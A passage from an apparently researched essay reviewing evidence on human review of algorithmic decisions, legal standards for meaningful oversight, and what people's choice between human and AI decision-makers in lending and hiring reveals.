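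### Letting people adjust the machine's answer

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) examined whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output, and whether their adjustments help. The study recruited 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich. Participants predicted how American high school pupils had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each pupil, such as family socio-economic status and favourite subject. More accurate predictions earned more money.

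Each participant made 20 predictions in four blocks. Before each block, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average, and selected estimates that never differed by more than two points. They randomly assigned participants either to submit the estimates unchanged (108 people) or to have the option of adjusting them (184 people).

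Participants who couldn't adjust the estimates chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust them raised that share by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in their predictions, at 48 on a 100-point scale compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points compared with 17.4, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance.

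The participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping them, but they were poor at choosing which ones to change. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of estimates, which were at least 26 points off, compared with 64% of the better ones, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst estimates. They also corrected the algorithm's estimates by less than the other person's, although the two sets were almost identical. Participants who received their preferred source were no better at correcting its estimates than those whom the researchers had assigned to the other source.

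Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an "emergency brake" on bad recommendations. That describes the result fairly, but the participants had no way to tell which recommendations were bad, because they saw only facts that the model had already used. The largest errors probably concerned pupils who did far better or worse than their profiles suggested, and participants could not have identified those pupils from the profiles. Without extra information, most adjustments only add random error.

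The participants chose a source of advice for predictions about somebody else, so the experiment did not test an opt-out, and the 66% does not estimate how many loan applicants would accept an algorithm's decision about their own loan. When the same participants were asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they answered 75 on average, where 100 meant always.

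A much larger set of experiments also suggests that people lose some of a good algorithm's accuracy when they work with it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two where people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it where the AI outperformed people. Losses were typical in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

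Models usually predict at least as well as people do, so a bank that shows its officers the model's score should expect their decisions to be more accurate than if they hadn't seen it, but less accurate than the model's own. This creates a conflict for anyone designing an opt-out, because hiding the score makes the officer's judgment independent but, on average, less accurate. An applicant who knows something about her finances that the model has missed may still reasonably want an officer who hasn't seen the score, since one who has seen a low score may be slower to believe her.

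### Overrides by professionals

Participants in these experiments were mostly laypeople with little information. Professionals who override algorithms at work often know more about the case, but many of them do no better.

The earlier finding that hiring managers' overrides led to worse hires comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who more often overrode the test hired people who left sooner. If managers had mainly been acting on good information that the test lacked, their overrides should have improved the results.

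In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most did no better than if they had picked the overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to striking events. The value to a defendant of a judge's freedom to override therefore depends heavily on which judge hears the case.

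The main evidence on the other side comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases it marks as most serious. The county later discovered that a software fault had given the tool wrong inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores to find out how workers had handled the errors.

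Call workers often made up for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the call workers had good reason for concern. The call workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all calls in the most serious category for investigation, including 57% of those that were there only because of the fault. Human review therefore gave limited protection to families that the tool had wrongly flagged.

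These results are compatible with the poor performance of judges and hiring managers, because the child-welfare workers caught an unusual kind of error. In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, whether or not the tool was right about the family. Workers could look up the correct records in the county's database, and callers often told them more. The workers had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who start after a tool arrives may not have that skill. Loan officers could likewise be good at noticing a stranger's debts in a credit file but poor at guessing when the model will be wrong about a borrower whose file is accurate.

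Professional overrides can also narrow or widen racial disparities, as two studies cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) show. In Allegheny County, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation, and workers' judgment reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended bail default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

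Lee and colleagues' own experiment tested whether a model's score sways admissions officers at a selective American university. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that differed only in which years of past admissions data they were trained on. The models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. Where the models disagreed, applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

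Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that officers' decisions hardly depend on which score they see. The experiment rules out a large average effect. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, and the margin of error includes an effect of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise a 4% chance of admission by more than a quarter. Every officer also saw some score, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one at all changed decisions. Admissions officers were also well placed to judge independently, because they could read recommendation letters that neither model had used, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. A loan officer with a short file and a score just below the bank's cut-off has much less information on which to base an independent judgment.

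### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for a human to oversee the decisions of government algorithms. He argues that they share two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Second, governments treat the presence of a human as a reason to allow algorithms they might otherwise have to reject. The policies therefore give false reassurance, and when something goes wrong, agencies and software vendors can blame the employee who approved the result.

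Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the system. He says a human reviewer does not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, but he doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

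One objection is that Green's first claim is too broad. The Allegheny workers did catch faulty scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that because any system can develop a technical fault, agencies should design tools that help people find mistakes. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence about each arrangement and Allegheny County has some. The disagreement is mostly about what to assume when there is no evidence, and most agencies have never tested their reviewers.

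Johann Laux (2023) agrees in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but he thinks institutions can be designed to account for this, much as democracies put checks on officials they don't fully trust. He also distinguishes human involvement in making a decision, as when a loan officer handles an opt-out, from involvement that corrects a decision afterwards, as when a loan officer hears an appeal.

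That distinction limits Green's criticism. A loan officer who doesn't see the algorithm's output isn't overseeing it, so research showing that people oversee algorithms badly doesn't count against this kind of opt-out. His point about false reassurance still applies. A bank could defend a faulty model by saying that every applicant was free to avoid it, which wouldn't help those who stayed with the model and were misjudged.

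### Legal tests of real review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which gives people a right to request review, defines "meaningful human review" in detail. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must also have training, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and understand the system's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors that produced the output. The definition also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output".

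An inspector can check most of these conditions from job descriptions, training records and access rights. The last is harder to check because it concerns how the reviewer reached a conclusion. A reviewer who almost never changes a decision may be deferring to the system or checking one that is very good. Frequent changes prove little either, because participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment changed most of the estimates they received and made them slightly worse overall. A company could get better evidence by recording reviewers' opinions before they see the output, or by including some cases with known errors. The definition requires neither, and it allows reviewers to see the AI's output first. The company also only has to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, which could make the definition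 and this limit more precise.

In the EU, the amount of human involvement determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. EU regulators' guidelines, quoted in Zwenne's lecture slides (2022), say that when a system produces what is in effect a recommendation, the decision is not solely automated if a human reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision. Zwenne adds that the human's involvement must not be merely symbolic. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority went further in draft guidance in March 2025. The draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case calls for it.

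The same authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and had closed accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. Suspended drivers lost their income from Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice, according to the regulator's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, which the European Data Protection Board published on 8 October. By then Uber had appealed, and no court had given a final judgment.

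The fine was large, but it gives little guidance on how much a reviewer has to do. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding rests on the "complete absence of human intervention". If an Uber employee had clicked to approve each suspension, the Dutch authority would have had to decide whether that click was meaningful. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that question in 2023, in a separate case brought by several drivers dismissed for alleged fraud. It held that the human involvement Uber described was not much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

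California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, sets a different test for discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, examples of the person's work, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

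Corroborating an output takes more than signing off on it, because the reviewer needs other evidence. But it is a form of AI-first review, in which the reviewer starts with the system's conclusion and looks for support. The worker has no choice about the process and learns of the system's role only afterwards, in a written notice. Workers can't sue under the act, so only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. How independent the review is will depend a good deal on whether they insist that the supporting evidence come from a source other than the system. According to SmarterArticles, Amazon told a federal labour agency in 2018 that its software tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings automatically, though the company said supervisors could override it. If an employer with a system like that checks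 a worker's personnel file to corroborate a low productivity score, it may find a series of warnings that the same system issued.

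## Who chooses the human decision-maker?

An opt-out directly changes decisions only for the people who use it, so its effect on accuracy depends on who they are. A model can be more accurate than loan officers on average but less accurate for the applicants who ask for an officer.

Suppose a bank lets loan applicants leave the AI track for a loan officer. Call the share who leave *s*, the officers' error rate on those people's applications *h*, and the model's error rate on the same applications *a*. If their leaving doesn't affect anyone else's decision, the bank's total error rate changes by

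*s* × (*h* − *a*)

Suppose the model errs on 10% of all applications and officers err on 20%. If a random 5% of applicants opt out, the overall error rate rises by 5% of 10 percentage points, or 0.5 points. Suppose instead that 5% of applicants have unusual files, on which the model errs 40% of the time and officers 25%. If only those applicants opt out, the overall error rate falls by 5% of 15 points, or 0.75 points. Officers do worse on unusual files than on ordinary ones, but the opt-out still helps because the model does even worse on the unusual files.

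No bank could expect such perfect sorting. In the second example, each person with an ordinary file who opts out raises the chance of an error in their case by about 11 percentage points, and there are 19 ordinary files for every unusual one. For total error to fall, people with unusual files must be more than about 14 times as likely to opt out as everyone else. Even if 70% of them opted out, the gain would disappear once about 5% of the other applicants did too. The numbers are invented, but the condition is hard to meet whenever unusual files are rare.

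The calculation treats a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad, but applicants don't. Someone the model would wrongly approve has no reason to opt out, so an opt-out can't correct that kind of mistake. Applicants also have a reason to opt out when the model would rightly refuse them, because a less predictable human decision-maker might approve the loan. The human track therefore tends to attract people who expect the model to refuse them, whether or not the refusal would be a mistake.

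### What job applicants chose

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest field experiment on such a choice, run in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for large American and European businesses. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The experiment randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills, and a human recruiter decided whether to offer them a job.

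About 13,000 applicants in the third group made a choice, and 78% of them chose the AI. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose the human. They averaged 3.14 on a six-level English scale, compared with 3.37, and 47.5 out of 100 on the analytical test, compared with 49.8.

The evidence for this sorting is weaker than the first comparison suggests. Some applicants dropped out between the interview and the test, and talking to an AI may have affected which ones did. Jabarian and Henkel therefore also compared applicants who had chosen an interviewer with applicants who had been randomly assigned the same kind of interviewer. The differences were in the same direction, but three of the four were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other characteristics.

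The 78% also doesn't measure how many people would accept an AI decision, because applicants chose only who would interview them and a human made every hiring decision. The AI agent told applicants at the start of the call that a human would decide. A person may be happy to answer an AI's questions while a recruiter decides, yet object to an AI that decides alone.

Convenience probably explains part of the AI's popularity. The AI agent could interview people at any hour, including right after they received the invitation. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the average wait for an interview was about half a day with the AI and almost two days with a recruiter. The medians were much closer, at roughly eight and twelve hours. How the company asked applicants to choose may also have mattered. If remote applicants didn't choose in time, the AI agent phoned them, explained how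 it worked and asked them to choose. Recruiters asked the in-person applicants. The AI's share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among in-person applicants. This gap is consistent with an effect of speed or of who asked the question, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

General attitudes to AI had a limited influence on applicants' choice of interviewer. In a survey that about 14% of invited applicants completed, 77% of those who thought AI would affect them positively at work had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to harm them.

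Many people who would choose a human if offered one will tolerate an AI if they have no choice. Among applicants given no choice, about 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to keep talking to the AI, although others may have hung up without giving a reason. Of those given a choice, 22% chose the human. An employer that counts only complaints about its AI would therefore underestimate how many people would use an opt-out.

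Applicants who chose a human recruiter may have slightly reduced their chances of a job offer. In the experiment, 9.7% of applicants assigned to the AI received offers, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a recruiter. The benefit seems to have gone mainly to weaker candidates. Among in-person applicants, recruiters gave fewer low scores and more medium scores to AI interviews than to their own, but about the same share of high scores. Weaker applicants were also more likely to choose the AI, although the experiment can't show that they knew they had more to gain from it.

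*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company, with the title Chief AI Economist, and agreed a further five-year research partnership with it.

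### Why surveys and experiments disagree

Surveys often find that people prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between the two in ten situations, most of which involved a serious risk. A strong majority preferred the human in every country. A short description of the human's expertise raised that majority by only 3 percentage points, while a short description of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11, and both descriptions together reduced it by 8.

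*Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), an earlier and smaller study, found people about equally divided. Sunstein and Reisch called their findings highly preliminary, but they too saw a large shift towards the algorithm once people knew what data it used. The later study is the better guide to national opinion. Both suggest that many people who say they want a human are comparing that human with an algorithm they know nothing about.

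In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants playing for real money chose an algorithm over a human decision-maker in about 64% of cases. The participants, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. The researchers then paired them up and let them choose whether a person with no stake in the result or an algorithm would decide how to divide each pair's tokens fairly. The algorithm was based on what 506 people in an earlier survey had considered fair.

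Once they saw the decisions, the students rated those made by humans about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on seven-point scales of fairness and satisfaction, even after Chugunova and Luhan adjusted for how many tokens the students had gained or lost. An opt-out records only which decision-maker people choose in advance, which is evidently different from whether they approve of the decision afterwards.

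In other paid experiments, people preferred humans even when the choice had real consequences. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (2026), Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler had participants do tasks and then choose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide which of two workers to hire. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, cite this experiment as evidence of aversion to algorithms. In their own paid experiment, willingness to apply for a position was 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men when ChatGPT evaluated the applications than when a human did.

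| Study | What people chose between | What depended on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | A human or an algorithm in ten described situations | Nothing | Strong majority for the human |
| Sunstein and Reisch | A human or an algorithm in various settings | Nothing | About even |
| Chugunova and Luhan | A person or an algorithm to divide earnings | A few euros | 64% for the algorithm |
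| Dargnies and colleagues | A manager or an algorithm to pick between two workers | Pay in the experiment | Aversion to the algorithm |
| Jabarian and Henkel | A human or an AI interviewer | A real job application | 78% for the AI |

The kind of human available probably explains some of the disagreement. The students in Hamburg could choose an anonymous, untrained person who was told only to "make a fair decision". Turning that person down is different from turning down a doctor or a judge. The students also knew that the algorithm drew on hundreds of people's views about the same tasks they had done, so those who chose it may have preferred many people's opinions to one person's. Chugunova and Luhan found no link between the choice and participants' attitudes to risk, which is some evidence against the idea that they merely feared an eccentric individual.

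The type of decision also matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which people judged human and algorithmic decisions similarly for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but considered algorithmic decisions less fair for hiring and evaluating work. Researchers usually classify dividing tokens between two strangers as a moral decision, although it may seem closer to scheduling than to judging someone's character.

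Surveys also often leave out costs and waiting times. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) presented consumers with decisions affecting their own welfare and varied what each decision-maker offered. People often preferred the algorithm, especially when it had advantages over the human. Brookings' summary of the research, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, reports that people favoured whichever option was cheaper, more accurate or faster, and that the stakes and the default setting also mattered. A bank that offers a choice between a loan officer next week and a model's answer in two minutes should therefore expect far fewer people to opt out than a survey about principles would suggest.

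Preferences may also change with use. Kaiser and colleagues found that people with good experiences of algorithms tended to prefer the algorithm once they had information about it. The survey can't show whether good experiences caused this preference, since people who like algorithms may use them more and remember them more favourably.

### Motives for choosing a human or an AI

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that generally performs better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, add a softer form, in which people prefer the human without clear evidence about which performs better. Most loan applicants would lack that evidence, because banks rarely publish the error rates of their models or their staff. An applicant is also not necessarily mistaken to avoid a model that is better on average, since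 it may handle her file badly.

The best-known explanation is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 finding that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. IMD's *Amazon's sexist hiring algorithm could still be better than a human* reports that, according to later research, people who see mistakes lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans. Chugunova and Luhan did not find this difference. Their participants reacted equally badly to decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness, whether an algorithm or a human made them. About 13% of the algorithm's decisions were of this kind, compared with 3% of the human ones.

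Most applicants considering opting out have not seen the model make any mistakes, so this motive should matter more for people whom a model has refused before and for those who have read about a scandal. They can't infer much about their present application from either experience, because a model that wrongly refused thousands of people in one well-known case may have an excellent record on applications like theirs. A model may also make a mistake about an applicant who has never heard of it failing.

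People also show the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". Across six experiments, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Unlike a loan applicant who has been refused, however, someone who receives advice can ignore it. These results are therefore better evidence of whether a loan officer will trust a model's score than of whether a borrower will accept one.

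Many people believe that their own case is special. Longoni and colleagues reported in 2019 that patients resisted medical AI because they feared it would overlook what was unique about them, and that those who considered themselves more unusual resisted more strongly. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's experiment, in which the algorithm did better on complex car loans, suggests that feeling unusual is a poor guide to whether a model will get a case wrong. This motive may therefore not bring the right applicants to the human track.

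People who expect discrimination can become more willing to choose the AI. Bigman and colleagues found in 2021 that people became more willing to let an algorithm make medical triage decisions when the researchers emphasised unequal outcomes between groups. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Krönung (2023) ran three studies with 1,107 participants to test whether women turn to algorithms when they expect their gender to count against them. According to Irlenbusch and colleagues, women's preference for the algorithm rose specifically when the human alternative was a man.

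Chugunova and Luhan looked for a similar effect and found none. In some of their sessions, the human decision-maker knew which of two paintings each participant preferred, and so had a reason to favour people with the same taste. This made no difference to the share of participants who chose the algorithm, even among those whose taste differed from the decision-maker's. But hardly anyone has been mistreated for preferring one painting to another, so we can't infer much from this result about the choices of a woman who faces an all-male hiring panel or a Black borrower who has had bad experiences with loan officers.

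People also fear bias in the algorithm. In the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, participants chose the algorithm more often when they knew it did not use gender to predict performance. An applicant who is told only that "AI" will decide may assume it uses information that makes it biased, so a bank could change who opts out just by publishing the model's inputs.

The evidence on women's choices is mixed. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for technology jobs, mainly because women expected it to be more objective. In their own experiment, AI evaluation discouraged women more than men. The results may differ because women have more cause to expect human prejudice when they apply to a technology company than when they send a short text to an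 unknown evaluator online. Irlenbusch and colleagues also note that applicants in the field experiment may have been responding to what the use of AI suggested about the employer, as well as to who would assess them.

Ability has no consistent effect either. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe work by Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons in which high performers tended to prefer an algorithm, while low performers preferred a human recruiter who might consider more than their results. In the Philippines, applicants with better test scores leaned towards the human. Both patterns make sense if people choose the track they expect to favour them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* also assumes that applicants choose this way, and warns that employers can use the choice against them.

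### Do people know when a model will misjudge them?

Loan applicants can choose well between a model and a human only if they can predict how the model will treat them and whether a human would do better. Irlenbusch and colleagues tested the first of these predictions. Their participants wrote an application and then decided whether to submit it under each of four arrangements, which ranged from evaluation by humans alone to evaluation by ChatGPT alone. Only the best applications in each group won the high payment, while participants who did not apply received a guaranteed one. The researchers had every application evaluated, including those not submitted, so they could compare people's decisions with their actual chances of winning.

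An earlier stage identified which participants liked to compete. Women who did not like competing received the best evaluations of any group when ChatGPT decided alone, but they underestimated their chances and applied least often. Men who liked competing were overconfident. Among competitive men evaluated by humans, those who applied had lower chances of success than those who did not. Competitive women judged their chances under ChatGPT fairly accurately.

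The experiment tested whether people would apply at all and measured how ChatGPT scored people. It did not test whether they would switch to a human or whether the scores were right. But if people misjudge a model in the same way when they can choose a human instead, some of those who opt out will be the people the model would have rated most highly, while overconfident people will stay and do badly.

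The token-division experiment in Hamburg is a smaller example of the same problem. Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human decision-maker. But the humans split tokens equally more often than the algorithm did, so they were more likely to take some of these participants' earnings away. A few may have wanted an equal split, but Chugunova and Luhan found that, on average, participants' ideas of fairness did not predict their choice.

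Applicants who can predict a refusal also may not be able to tell whether it would be a mistake. A borrower may correctly expect the model to turn her down but wrongly believe that she would repay. This overconfidence makes a correct refusal look like an error, which gives people who are poor risks a sincere reason to ask for a human. An applicant with an unusual but sound file may not know that the model handles files like hers badly, because people can discover this only by comparing many predictions with later outcomes.

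People are best placed to know about errors in specific facts, such as a stranger's debts on their credit record. A bank could help such people decide whether to opt out by first showing applicants the data that the model will use. But once an applicant spots a false debt, the bank can delete it and run the model again without involving a loan officer.

None of these experiments measured how often the AI and the human evaluators were each wrong about the people who opted out of AI. Jabarian and Henkel recorded who chose the human but had no AI hiring decisions to check. Irlenbusch and colleagues evaluated everyone but did not let participants switch evaluators.

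A bank could measure how often its model and its loan officers make mistakes on applicants who opt out. The model would still score their applications, but the bank would hide the scores from the officers and later compare the model's predictions and the officers' decisions with who repaid. Borrowers whom the officers refused would have no repayment record, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues also faced with jailed defendants. The bank could solve it by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting some extra losses. If the model were more accurate than the officers even for applicants who opted out, the opt-out would be raising total error, however strongly those applicants felt that their cases needed a human.

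## What does the choice tell the decision-maker about the person?

If a bank lets loan applicants opt out of an AI decision, each applicant's choice gives it information before anyone reads the file. The bank can't see why a particular woman chose a loan officer, but it can check whether earlier applicants who did so repaid their loans, and treat her accordingly. Opting out can therefore help or hurt her because of what the bank infers from it, however well the loan officer judges her case.

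### Working out what a choice implies

Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants for a job are qualified, and that 30% of the qualified and 15% of the unqualified choose a human interviewer over an AI one. The human then gets 150 qualified applicants and 75 unqualified ones, so someone who chose the human has a 67% chance of being qualified. The AI gets 350 qualified applicants and 425 unqualified ones, which makes the chance 45%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

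P(qualified | chose human) = (0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The employer has changed its estimate of an applicant's chance of being qualified from 50% to either 67% or 45%, depending on the applicant's choice, without interviewing anyone. If the estimate rises for one group, it must fall for the other, because half of all applicants are still qualified.

The interview doesn't remove the difference. Suppose a qualified applicant is three times as likely as an unqualified one to interview well, with either interviewer. An employer that ignores the choice estimates a 75% chance that anyone who interviews well is qualified. An employer that uses it estimates 86% for those who chose the human and 71% for those who chose the AI. If it hires only above 73%, it will hire an applicant who chose the human and reject one who chose the AI, even if their interviews were equally good.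 Some of the 350 qualified people who chose the AI may have done so only because it could interview them at night, but they need a better interview to be hired because a smaller share of the people who chose the AI are qualified.

The same choice can have the opposite meaning elsewhere. Suppose 90% of loan applicants would repay and 10% would default. If 10% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default opt out of the bank's model, then 18% of the people who opt out would default, compared with 9% of those who stay with the model. An applicant can't tell from the form whether the bank sees opting out as a good or bad sign.

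In real data the signal may be weak. Applicants in the Philippines who chose a human recruiter scored only about two points out of 100 higher on the analytical test than those who chose the AI. If 24% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified chose the human in the example above, the chance of being qualified would be 55% for those who chose the human and 49% for those who didn't, and a decent interview would be far more informative than the choice.

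People who avoid AI decisions are also sometimes the stronger candidates. Aka and colleagues describe a 2026 trial with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI evaluated cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, and the most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to be put off. Those people left the process rather than switching to a human, so the trial didn't test an opt-out. But an employer that assumed applicants reluctant to face an AI were weak would have been wrong about many of them.

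Employers have a growing reason to look for such clues. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate, because weak applicants could produce impressive text with little effort. An applicant's choice of interviewer is harder to improve with ChatGPT than a cover letter is.

### Jabarian and Reshidi's model

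The economists Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi analysed this problem in *Choice as Signal* (2025), using data from the experiment in the Philippines. According to a secondhand account, HCL Review's *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, they assume that applicants have several abilities and that human and AI interviewers measure each with different precision. Applicants know their own strengths and weaknesses and pick the interviewer who will make them look best. The employer sees the interview result and decides whether to hire.

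The model has three cases, which differ in whether the employer uses applicants' choice of interviewer and whether applicants realise this. The table compares the results, as reported by Chicago Booth, with those of a system that assigns applicants an interviewer without asking them.

| Case | Employer | High-ability applicants | Low-ability applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer ignores the choice | Loses | Gain | Gain |
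| Employer uses it, applicants unaware | Gains | Gain | Lose |
| Employer uses it, applicants know | Gains slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

A simplified version with one ability explains the pattern. Applicants' ability averages 50 out of 100. One interviewer is accurate, so the employer's estimate of an applicant is 90% interview score and 10% the average of 50. The other interviewer is erratic, so the employer weights the score and the average equally. An applicant with a true ability of 30 can expect an estimate of 32 from the accurate interviewer and 40 from the erratic one. An applicant with an ability of 70 can expect 68 and 60. If the employer assigns interviewers by coin toss, the first applicant can expect an estimate of 36 and the second 64.

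When applicants can choose, the weak one picks the erratic interviewer and gets 40, and the strong one picks the accurate interviewer and gets 68. Both do better than with the coin toss. The employer loses, because it overrates weak applicants and hires more of them.

Eventually the employer notices that people who choose the erratic interviewer average 35 and people who choose the accurate one average 65. It starts from those averages instead of 50 and keeps the same weights. The strong applicant's estimate rises to 69.5, and the weak applicant's falls to 32.5, below the 36 he could expect from a coin toss. He had been relying on the employer to assume he was average when it lacked good evidence, but his choice now leads it to assume he is below average.

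If he knows what the employer is doing, he can switch to the accurate interviewer and get 33.5, which is a little better but still below 36. As more weak applicants switch, the average of the group they join falls, and the strong applicants in it lose part of their advantage. This may be why the employer and the strong applicants gain only slightly in the third case.

### What the experiment measured

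The gains and losses in the table come from the model. The experiment recorded which interviewer people chose, how they scored on the tests, and whether they got, started and kept a job. It did not compare an employer that used the choice with one that ignored it, or applicants who knew their choice would be used with applicants who didn't.

The conditions came closest to the case where the employer ignores the choice. According to Jabarian and Henkel, recruiters handling remote applications couldn't tell whether an applicant had chosen the AI or the company had assigned it. Recruiters in the walk-in offices knew because they asked applicants themselves, but the company told them to apply the same criteria to everyone.

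In that case the model predicts more job offers, but the experiment's totals show no increase. About 9.2% of the applicants who had a choice received an offer. The expected rate was about 9.5%, based on the offer rates among applicants without a choice and how many applicants chose each interviewer. The difference is within the margin of error, which allows for an increase of at most about 0.3 percentage points. The model may still be right about the direction of the effect, but letting people choose did the company little harm here.

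One possible reason is that the two interviewers were too similar for applicants to exploit the difference. HCL Review reports preliminary estimates of precision (higher is better) of 7.95 for the human and 7.86 for the AI in judging language, and 7.55 for the human and 9.66 for the AI in judging analytical skill. These figures may be unreliable, since the article's reference list credits *Choice as Signal* to the wrong pair of researchers. If they are correct, they are hard to square with the idea that strong applicants seek out the more precise interviewer, because applicants with better analytical scores leaned towards the human even though the AI judged analytical skill more precisely.

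Jabarian and Reshidi also simulated giving every applicant both interviews, which no company did in the experiment. According to HCL Review, this produced the best overall outcome, with about 7% more offers and 24% fewer involuntary separations. Florida State University's *FSU economics professor studying AI’s impact on hiring* (2026) reports that Jabarian, Henkel and Reshidi are now studying how choice changes screening and what happens when competing employers use similar AI interviewers. They plan to contribute a chapter to a book due in January 2027.

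### Unravelling

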